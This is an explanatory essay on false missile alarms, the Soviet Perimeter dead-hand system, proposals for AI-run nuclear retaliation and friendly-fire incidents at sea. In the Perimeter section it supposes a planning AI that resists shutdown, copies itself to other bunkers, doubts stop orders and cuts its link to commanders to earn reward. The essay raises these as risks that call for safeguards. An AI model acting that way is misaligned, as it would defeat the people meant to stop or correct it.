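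The fault first appeared for six seconds on 28 May, and nobody acted on it. It returned at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence of events.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles, and soon afterwards 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start engines |
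| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, apparently reported by the early-warning radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200, and its duty officer calls a display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have all landed already, and the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

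SAC staff telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that it had no sign of a launch. The direct satellite and radar feeds showed nothing either. Hart and Goldwater also report that the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack and that different command posts were seeing different things. The officers at the Pentagon had further evidence of a false alarm because they were unharmed after 220 missiles had supposedly landed. Brown told Carter that the right people recognised the false alarm within two or three minutes.

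Ending the alert still took half an hour, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile. The senators explain that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling it also triggered protective measures. Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off because the conference had begun. The plane left after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post taxied into position, but a watch officer held it there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon.

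The warning calls to Brzezinski probably came on the night of 3 June 1980. In Robert Gates's memoir, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then rang again to say 2,200. In a third call, a minute before he meant to wake Carter, Brzezinski learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits better because that night's false display began at 2:26 a.m. and the count at SAC rose from 200 to 2,020.

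NORAD then ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. Its engineers had added software to catch the error, but the error recurred on 6 June and the software failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again. The Pentagon convened a display conference two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the data. SAC ended its alert at 17 minutes. GAO lists the display conference as another threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says officers kept it below that level.

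The most useful repairs were simple. NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. Under a new rule in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD paper from July 1980, SAC's bomber crews would no longer respond to NORAD's processed numbers alone, and SAC would wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors.

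A computer could apply that rule. A machine with retaliation authority would have held fire in June 1980 if it required direct sensor data, but if it trusted NORAD's messages, it would have received what looked like a valid report of 2,020 missiles. People noticed that the numbers made no sense, a check that is harder to specify in advance. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, a 2023 post on russianforces.org, treats the episode as one of the few real examples of how people, organisations and information interact in nuclear decisions.

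### Petrov's five missiles, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American Minuteman missile, and then of four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that received the satellite data. He told headquarters that it was a false alarm. In a 1999 interview with the Washington Post, Petrov said he had taken about five minutes to decide, while screens flashed around him. He doubted the warning mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and because the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radars controlled by another command centre showed no attack. UPI (2019) reports that the cause was sunlight reflected from clouds.

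Petrov was guessing to some extent. In 2013 he told the BBC that the odds had seemed about even, and that he felt relieved only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. American records give timings from several command posts, but the account of this night comes largely from later recollections. Those recollections do not establish whether any Soviet forces had begun to prepare.

There are good reasons to doubt the common claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, because his superiors might not have launched on a mistaken report. The report would have gone to the headquarters of the warning system, then to the general staff, and only then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. They would have seen five missiles on one satellite system and nothing on radar. Radars cannot see over the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection at five minutes proved little, but perhaps ten minutes later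 they should have detected any real warheads.

Waiting those ten minutes would have done little to weaken the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, because five Minutemen could carry at most 15 warheads and the country had about 1,400 land-based missiles. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single source of data. The Russian government had an interest in saying so, but American procedures worked in much the same way.

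The argument that Petrov mattered rests on how frightened his superiors were. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Andropov was seriously ill, and the leadership feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond, the same fear that led to the Perimeter system. If Petrov had confidently reported an attack, tired and suspicious people would have had to decide whether to wait about ten minutes for radar to confirm it. It is reasonable to say that Petrov reduced the risk of war, but not that war would otherwise have followed.

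### Sound checks or good luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people assessed the data at every stage and only they could order action. *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), a State Department memo, likened the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct part in decisions to retaliate. The timings support both accounts, since in each American case officers had serious doubts within about three minutes and no alarm led to the conference that would have included the president.

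GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticisms, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have been far more dangerous if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them. This was a realistic possibility. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one led to a threat assessment conference. If the November 1979 test data had appeared during such an exercise, the satellites would have shown real launches.

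Wright also credits low tension in November 1979 with making officers sceptical from the start. This explains less about the later alarms, since the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan by June 1980 and relations were worse still in 1983. But those alarms were also less convincing, because the chip produced nonsense in 1980 and the Soviet satellites reported an implausibly small attack in 1983. Only the November display looked like a competent first strike. In these three cases, the checks therefore never faced a realistic false attack during a crisis, and their success is weaker evidence that they would work in that situation than Brown's memos imply.

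Precautions such as starting bomber engines were also dangerous, even though they could be reversed, because an opponent whose sensors detected them might not know they were only precautions. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond with one of their own. A Pentagon official would not rule it out, and said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

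False alarms can also weaken the response to a real attack. Brown worried that repeated errors would lead people to ignore a true warning. In June, the controllers seemed confused after they had identified the bad data, and the senators asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began with similar errors.

### Who still plans to launch on warning

One remedy is to make the decision less urgent. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), Odom urged that the United States become able to survive a very large attack and respond when the president chose, instead of in the "five or ten minutes" that NORAD provided. Wright made a similar case in 2015. Even if Russia destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles, submarines would still carry about 1,050 warheads, so being able to fire the land-based missiles early adds little to deterrence. Defenders of early launch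 reply that a president should have every option. The United States has kept the option through successive policy reviews, and Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the grounds for nuclear use.

China has been moving towards the same posture, which the Pentagon calls "early warning counterstrike". In its annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. It added that Chinese satellites could reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes, and that large ground radars could provide a second source of warning. China says that it will never use nuclear weapons first, and its leader agreed with the American president in 2024 that people should control any decision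 to use them. But a launch on a false warning would be a first use, even if the person who ordered it believed that China was under attack.

Wright's argument about submarines is weaker for China, whose submarine force is much smaller than America's. China can also use mobile launchers to preserve its missiles without firing early. But its fixed silos give Chinese commanders the same reason to hurry that American and Soviet commanders had.

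## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership is dead

A government that fears losing its missiles may also fear losing the people who can order their launch. The Soviet Union prepared for this with a *dead hand*, a system for retaliating when the leadership is dead or out of contact. Its official name was Perimeter.

David Hoffman, author of the late Cold War history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation" in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to base Pershing II missiles in Europe. A decapitation strike is a nuclear attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order a response. Soviet communications were also fragile. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded study, includes an interview with Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the rocket forces' committee on science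 and technology. He calculated that after a full-scale attack the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles, while the rocket forces' own institute estimated 10 per cent.

Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, had the job of perfecting a "partially automatic" system for retaliating after the leadership was dead. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

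### How Perimeter is reported to work

Yarynich described the system to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). The sequence below combines his account with Hoffman's and with *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book edited by the researcher Pavel Podvig.

1. In a crisis, the supreme commander gives advance permission for this kind of retaliation, and the military switches the system on. In normal times it is off.
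2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground shock, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
3. Other equipment checks the line to the General Staff, the military's top command body. If the line still works and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, since people who can order a counterattack are presumably alive.
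4. If there have been explosions and the line is dead, the authority to launch passes to a duty crew in a protected bunker. Hoffman describes a concrete globe deep underground, where officers go through a checklist of three conditions: permission from the leadership, loss of contact with it, and nuclear explosions.
5. The crew launches command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. For 20 to 50 minutes they fly over the missile fields, broadcasting the launch order and the codes that unlock the weapons.
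6. Missiles in silos receive the broadcast and can launch without any action by their own crews.

American intelligence tracked a test of this chain on 13 November 1984. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair (1993) reconstructs the test from interviews with people who had designed and operated the system, and with American officials. In his account, the General Staff sent an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station ordered the launch of a command rocket from a test site at Kapustin Yar. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which launched 40 minutes after the rocket and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula.

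The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but it cannot show whether people or sensors would have started the relay in a war. The witnesses disagree about that.

### Whether anyone in the bunker decides

| Witness | Position | Account of the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | American analyst | A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest is automatic |
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces | Once the system is on, sensors launch the command rockets and nobody needs to press a button |
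| Vitalii Kataev | Former arms adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee | Leaders remove a block, and sensors then launch the command rockets |
| Viktor Surikov | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | He designed a sensor trigger, but the military rejected it |
| Andrian Danilevich | Former General Staff adviser on doctrine | The military considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous |
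| Yarynich | Officer who worked on Perimeter | Launch authority passes to the crew in the bunker |

They disagree about the fourth and fifth steps, where sensor readings either launch the command rockets directly or allow a crew to launch them. Everyone who describes a working system says that somebody has to switch it on first. They also agree that missiles in the field could launch without their crews, so evidence of automation there does not show whether the bunker was automated.

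Korobushin had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, so his testimony deserves weight. But he gave it in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part, so the two men are not fully independent witnesses. Hines and colleagues usually tried to question officials separately for this reason. Surikov also said that Korobushin advised Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, to reject the sensor trigger. Korobushin may have had a motive to exaggerate, because he was telling an American that a published US nuclear strategy would have been futile.

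The evidence that the Soviet Union never deployed an automatic trigger also has weaknesses. Danilevich described command missiles that launched after seismic signs of a massive strike, agreed that somebody had to push a button, and then said that the Soviet Union had never put the automatic idea into practice. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) leaves open whether the automatic trigger ever became fully operational. Podvig's volume concludes that the Soviet Union never deployed it, but relies heavily on earlier work by Blair and Yarynich, so it adds little independent confirmation.

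A crew probably did remain in the sequence. Yarynich and Surikov both worked on the technology, and their accounts are consistent. Blair himself later described the retaliation as "semi-automatic". But the evidence is mostly what a few people remembered or chose to say, and nobody has published the design documents that would settle the matter.

### The automatic versions that were rejected

At least two fully automatic designs seem to have existed. Surikov's design used light, seismic and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Akhromeev later rejected it, probably after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

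The other design used a timer. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the supreme commander could have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set period, the command rockets would have launched automatically. This would have let the leaders cancel retaliation if the warning was false, and guaranteed it if they died. Officials rejected this plan because they might not have been able to stop the process once it had begun.

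The timer would have put a human on the loop, able to stop a launch but not needed to start one. This was dangerous because the system was meant for use when everybody who could stop it might be dead. A faulty radio link could have started a nuclear war. The crewed version puts a human back in the loop, because a broken link can give the officers permission to launch but cannot launch anything by itself.

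Danilevich objected that "automation is automation" and could cause an accidental nuclear war. He also thought it had become less necessary by the time of his 1992 interview. Better early warning and missiles ready to fire in seconds gave several leaders time to confer, and mobile missiles and submarines provided a reserve that an enemy could hardly destroy. He thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage.

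### What the design had to protect

A system for retaliating after the leaders are dead works only if it outlasts them. According to Korobushin, the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 3,412 pounds per square inch, more than twice the figure he gave for other Soviet missiles. Engineers also shielded the rockets against electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics. Blair's account says the radio station sent its orders through a buried antenna to launch sites up to 600 miles away.

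All this protects the system against the same events that would remove human control. An attack on Moscow could kill the people authorized to order it to stand down and destroy the line that would carry the order. The system must therefore be able to work without hearing from them, and anyone inside the bunker may find it hard to tell whether the leaders are dead or only cut off.

This is a survivability requirement, not one of the three things called self-preservation. Engineers chose the thickness of the concrete, and the system made no plans to stay in operation. Perimeter didn't need a self-protection rule, because a hardened silo takes no action against a threat. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Perimeter would have resisted if the General Staff had switched it off after a crisis.

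Suppose a planning AI had the same task, with the goal of ensuring retaliation for any attack that kills the leadership. Omohundro's argument would apply even at the end of a crisis, because switching the AI off would make retaliation for a later attack less likely. The AI might copy itself to other bunkers or find reasons to doubt the order to stop. Forged orders would be a particularly hard problem, because an enemy planning to kill the leadership would have a strong motive to send one, and the leaders who could confirm a genuine order might already be dead. The NATO cyber-defence agent faces a less deadly version of this problem, because it has to keep working when malware cuts its link to human experts.

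A planner might also treat the checklist as evidence to weigh rather than as a set of requirements. In the crewed version of Perimeter, all three conditions must hold before the crew may launch, but a planner could decide that a silent General Staff and a suspicious tremor were enough. If its designers had rewarded it for retaliating, it could also gain by cutting its line to the General Staff, as the drone in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment destroyed the communication tower. Designers could reduce these dangers by enforcing the conditions with separate equipment that the AI cannot influence. They could also avoid them by using AI only to interpret the sensors, which doesn't require planning.

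### Yarynich's case for waiting, and the objections

Yarynich thought that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the leader could switch it off. If it was real, retaliation would follow even if the leader died. If Stanislav Petrov had reported the warning of five missiles in September 1983 as a real attack, a working Perimeter would have given Yuri Andropov an alternative to launching at once or risking no response. Another of Thompson's sources, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter's purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

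The argument can be made more exact. Let w be the chance that a warning is real, R the harm that a leader sees in failing to retaliate, and F the harm of launching on a false alarm. Assume that without a dead hand, a leader who waits through a real attack cannot retaliate at all. Launching then looks better when wR is greater than (1 − w)F. If a dead hand would retaliate with probability s, waiting risks only (1 − s)R, so launching looks better only when

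w > F / (F + (1 − s)R).

If R and F are equal, a dead hand that is 90 per cent reliable raises the threshold for launching from 50 to 91 per cent. For a frightened leader who sets R at nine times F, it raises the threshold from 10 to 53 per cent. This large improvement depends on the leader trusting the system. If the same leader thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of working, the threshold rises only to 14 per cent.

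Surikov's testimony suggests that few Soviet leaders had such trust. He told Hines and colleagues that the truly knowledgeable leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, so the basic posture was to strike first. Other officials denied any intention of starting a nuclear war. There is no record of a Soviet leader using Perimeter to wait out a warning, so the benefit Yarynich described remains theoretical.

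The requirement for nuclear explosions is a safeguard against false warnings. Those of 1979, 1980 and 1983 could not have met it, because bad data does not cause the ground tremors that an explosion does. But a single nuclear accident in Moscow might meet two conditions at once by setting off the sensors and cutting the line to the General Staff. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger the system, Korobushin answered that it was not switched on. That is reassuring in peacetime, but the leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, when Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch clearly rose.

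The crew is another safeguard, though perhaps a weak one. In 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command could telephone NORAD and ask whether it saw any missiles. Officers in the bunker could not call the General Staff, because a dead line is one of the conditions on their checklist. They would be trained to follow checklists and would have evidence all around them that their country had been destroyed. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, and he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

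If they launched the missiles, nobody could recall them, not even a minister who emerged from a shelter ten minutes later and restored the telephone line.

Soviet secrecy also undermined the system as a deterrent, because the United States could not fear a system it didn't know about. An American president might have attacked the Soviet leadership hoping to prevent retaliation. *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that the Soviets kept the system secret because they feared the United States would find a way to disable it, and that they had built it partly to deter themselves. Secrecy did not interfere with deterring themselves, since only Soviet leaders needed to know that they could wait before launching.

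The United States dealt with the same fear by giving more people the authority to launch. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This required less machinery than Perimeter but spread the power to start a nuclear war more widely. Blair wanted the United States to revoke the authority and prepare to take all nuclear forces off alert.

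### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed giving AI the job of retaliation. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times as fast as sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, compared with about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile.

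They considered three other remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could base weapons close to its adversaries, so that they would have just as little time to respond and more reason to negotiate. Each had serious drawbacks, so they suggested a fourth. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and an AI system would detect an attack, select the matching response and order it.

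*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) notes the proposed AI's similarities to the Soviet system, but the differences are more worrying. Perimeter acts only after nuclear weapons explode, while the AI would be useful mainly because it could act before then. It would therefore depend on the kind of warning data that was wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983. It would also assess the attack and choose among responses itself. The president would be giving a machine retaliation authority, whereas the officers in the Soviet bunker still had to approve the launch.

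Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged some of the problems, including that nobody can train an AI on repeated nuclear wars the way a Go-playing program learns from millions of games. They thought a narrow system choosing among planned options was more realistic than a general one that learned for itself, and wrote that AI might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree". That benefit has to be weighed against the risk of an accidental nuclear war. They also said they cared more about getting Americans to face the shrinking decision time than about which remedy the country chose.

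O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the president's time to respond to an attack had not shrunk much. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched on a long-range missile, is slower than an ordinary warhead over a long flight, so it gives the president more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of the command that directs American nuclear forces. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could threaten Washington with little warning. They could do that during the Cold War too, but the age of the threat doesn't reduce the danger.

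O'Brien's argument about data is stronger. Go players can see every stone, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy would first feed false information to American sensors and might then destroy the sensors and communication networks. An AI that launched whenever its data disappeared would be dangerous, while one that tolerated missing data might fail in the attack it was built for. People would struggle with this too, but O'Brien saw no sign that a computer would do better, and would use AI only to help people decide.

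He also listed cheaper ways to keep command intact, including mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed orders aboard missile submarines for use if the government is destroyed. The sealed orders are also a dead hand, but they leave the decision to a crew with hours or days to look for signs that their country still exists.

Official American policy has not followed Lowther and McGiffin. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia is not a party to the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev publicly invoked Russia's dead hand as a threat in a social-media exchange with Donald Trump. Trump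 said on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response.

By 2026 some of the concern had moved from machines that launch missiles to machines that advise the people who do. O'Brien prefers an arrangement in which AI helps interpret the data and a person decides. Erskine and Miller's objection about deference to machines applies to this arrangement if the person has six minutes and no other source of information. Promises of human control also leave open when that control takes place. A supporter of the 2019 proposal could say that the president already made the human decision by choosing the responses in advance, even if nobody checks whether the attack is real.

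## Warships that fire in self-defence, from the Stark to the Gettysburg

Accidents involving warships show how well people can check a warning when they have only a minute or two. The frigate USS Stark reacted too late in 1987. The cruisers USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg shot down harmless aircraft. An automatic gun on the frigate USS Jarrett hit an American battleship.

### Layers, modes and the people who can hold fire

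American cruisers and destroyers use Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and missile launchers. They first fire long-range interceptors such as the Standard Missile-2 (SM-2) at an incoming missile. Some ships also carry the shorter-range Rolling Airframe Missile, and the Phalanx gun is the last resort. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to destroy a Houthi missile about a mile away.

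The table shows roughly how long a low-flying missile takes to reach the ship after it enters each layer.

| Layer | Approximate reach | Missile at 600 knots | Missile at half a nautical mile per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-2, limited by the horizon | 10 nautical miles | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Rolling Airframe Missile | 5 nautical miles | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Phalanx | 1 nautical mile | 6 seconds | 2 seconds |

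Once a threat is inside the Phalanx layer, nobody has 15 seconds to make a decision, so officers have to choose the gun's mode beforehand. In automatic mode the gun fires unless somebody stops it, and in standby it has power but does not fire.

Aegis gives officers more choices. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes its four levels of automation. In manual mode, operators direct each engagement. In "Semi-Auto", the system prepares the shot and a person decides whether to take it. "Auto SM" automates more of the preparation but still requires a person to act before a missile leaves. Only "Auto-Special" fires without waiting for a person. It engages any track that meets preset conditions, while a person supervises and can intervene.

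The crew can also turn a Fire Inhibit Switch, which breaks the electrical circuit to the weapons. Software cannot fire through a broken circuit, so a switch like this would still work on an AI that had learned to resist shutdown, if someone turned it in time.

### The Stark's silent gun, 1987

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the Stark in the Persian Gulf. The missiles killed 37 sailors and wounded 21 (Crane 2019, *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*). Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and the crew did not expect an attack.

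An official timeline in the Los Angeles Times (1987) shows that the Stark's crew reacted late. They took the jet's radar signal for a search signal rather than one that guides a missile. They sent a first radio warning when the jet was about 12 nautical miles away, and a second 37 seconds later. The ship's fire-control radar locked on to the jet about five seconds before a missile struck, and the ship never fired.

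According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the pilot was already firing the second missile when the crew first called. The crew then put the Phalanx gun in standby. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons when the captain is away. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* that the ship also failed to turn to a position from which the gun could fire, so switching the gun to automatic might not have been enough.

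In his official investigation, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp concluded that the existing rules allowed the Stark to defend itself before being hit. The officers spent the available time working out whether the pilot was hostile. Of the four cases, this is the strongest for giving a gun the authority to fire in self-defence, though someone would still have had to switch the gun on.

### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

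On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot down the airliner with SM-2 missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the official investigation by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

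The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, and Aegis recorded both correctly. But an operator linked the track to a military code, probably from an aircraft still at the airport, and others began to call it an F-14 fighter. Shortly before the launch, crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Fogarty suggested that stress had led them to unconsciously distort the data to fit what they already believed, which the report called "scenario fulfillment". One officer warned that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning but still fired.

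The chairman's endorsement in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) lists "the STARK tragedy" among the incidents that had shown the risks of the Gulf mission. After the attack on the Stark, the United States had revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. So the captain of the Vincennes had clear encouragement to fire early, whether or not he was frightened.

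That encouragement alone cannot explain the decision. David Carlson, commanding the nearby frigate USS Sides, watched the same aircraft with the same recent history in mind and judged that it was not a threat. The Vincennes was in a gun battle, and its captain was receiving false reports that the climbing airliner was a diving fighter. The attack on the Stark probably made captains more willing to fire on such reports, but it did not cause the errors in them.

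### The Jarrett's automatic gun, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards the battleship USS Missouri and its escorts. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. The Missouri had launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that reflects radar and can draw a missile away. The USS Jarrett's Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri, two or three miles away, but injured nobody.

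The Stark and the Jarrett were frigates of the same class with the same type of gun. The Stark's crew left the gun in standby, and 37 people died. The Jarrett's gun, left in automatic during a real missile attack, fired on a friendly decoy. A missile in the air was reason enough to choose automatic, so the setting may not have been a lesson from the Stark.

A Phalanx in automatic mode follows a self-protection rule that covers the whole ship. The gun has no fear or memory of earlier losses, and it cannot wait for a second check before firing unless people build one in.

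### The Gettysburg before the shooting, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets from USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was protecting from Houthi attacks in the Red Sea. It destroyed one. The Navy published a redacted version of its 152-page investigation a year later.

The cruiser commanded air and missile defence for the whole strike group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days.

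Officers on the carrier controlled the fighters, and the Gettysburg's crew controlled the missiles that might hit them, so the two ships needed a shared plan. But the cruiser's crew took no part in planning that night's air strike on Houthi targets in Yemen. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by an Indian Air Force officer (Shukla, 2026), says that the crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing and that the slides left out the plan for the defending fighters.

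The ship had three electronic aids for recognising friendly aircraft, all with known problems. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Link 16 is a radio network on which aircraft and ships share their positions. Cooperative Engagement Capability combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The log recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the previous week. IFF failed five more times in the five hours before the shooting, and each time the crew reset it without telling the strike group. Air Force Times reported that Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. Greenwich time, which the Navy used in its records.

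The Houthis responded to the air strike sooner than expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The strike group reassigned some of the returning jets to defend its ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, called superiors to raise concerns, and later told investigators that the reassignment came as a surprise. The change meant more friendly aircraft would be flying near the ships at times the cruiser's crew did not expect.

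By 11 p.m. most of the jets had landed, and people aboard the Gettysburg believed that all had. A new team had just taken over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat. They did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the firing. The radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble, TWZ reports in *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

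In Shukla's chronology, the cruiser detected two tracks at 11:23, which the crew labelled "unknown" and took for cruise missiles. The captain, the tactical action officer and the officer responsible for anti-air warfare handled the decision. At 11:24 the crew announced over the radio that they were engaging and fired an SM-2 "in self-defence". They fired another at the second track about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26, but on either account the officers had only a minute or two to decide.

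The first jet was flying at 300 knots, 2,000 feet up, and had checked in with the carrier to land. Its crew saw the launch and thought the cruiser was shooting at a drone. Then the missile turned towards them. Both ejected before it hit, and rescuers recovered them from the sea.

### Five minutes without an order to cease fire

The strike group used *command by negation*, in which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior forbids it. A human on the loop supervises a machine in the same way that the superior supervises a captain. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work and whose commanders can see the battle clearly. The group's IFF and data links were faulty, so it needed tighter procedures.

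At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had called a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who monitored the fight for the admiral, took almost five minutes to order the cruiser to hold or cease fire. The two launches were only about 40 seconds apart, so the order would have had to come about seven times faster to prevent the second.

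TWZ reports that people called for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew ignored the calls or did not hear them. Investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up, and insisting, when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

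Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published months before the Navy's findings, gives retired captain Kevin Eyer's unofficial account of who might have spoken up. Eyer, who commanded three Aegis cruisers, says one operator on the Gettysburg had earlier received a valid IFF reply from the jet. Another recognised its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air defence radio that the aircraft was friendly, but did not keep repeating it. If Eyer is right, at least three people had information identifying the jet as friendly, and none of them got it to the captain.

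Eyer also says that Aegis automatically queries a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. But if the ship's IFF receiver is broken, a friendly aircraft's reply doesn't register, and Aegis can still fire, as it could at an enemy missile that sent no reply. Eyer blames software faults that delayed IFF, Link 16 and electronic warfare messages, and says nobody had told the crew about them. The Navy has since confirmed part of this. One Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

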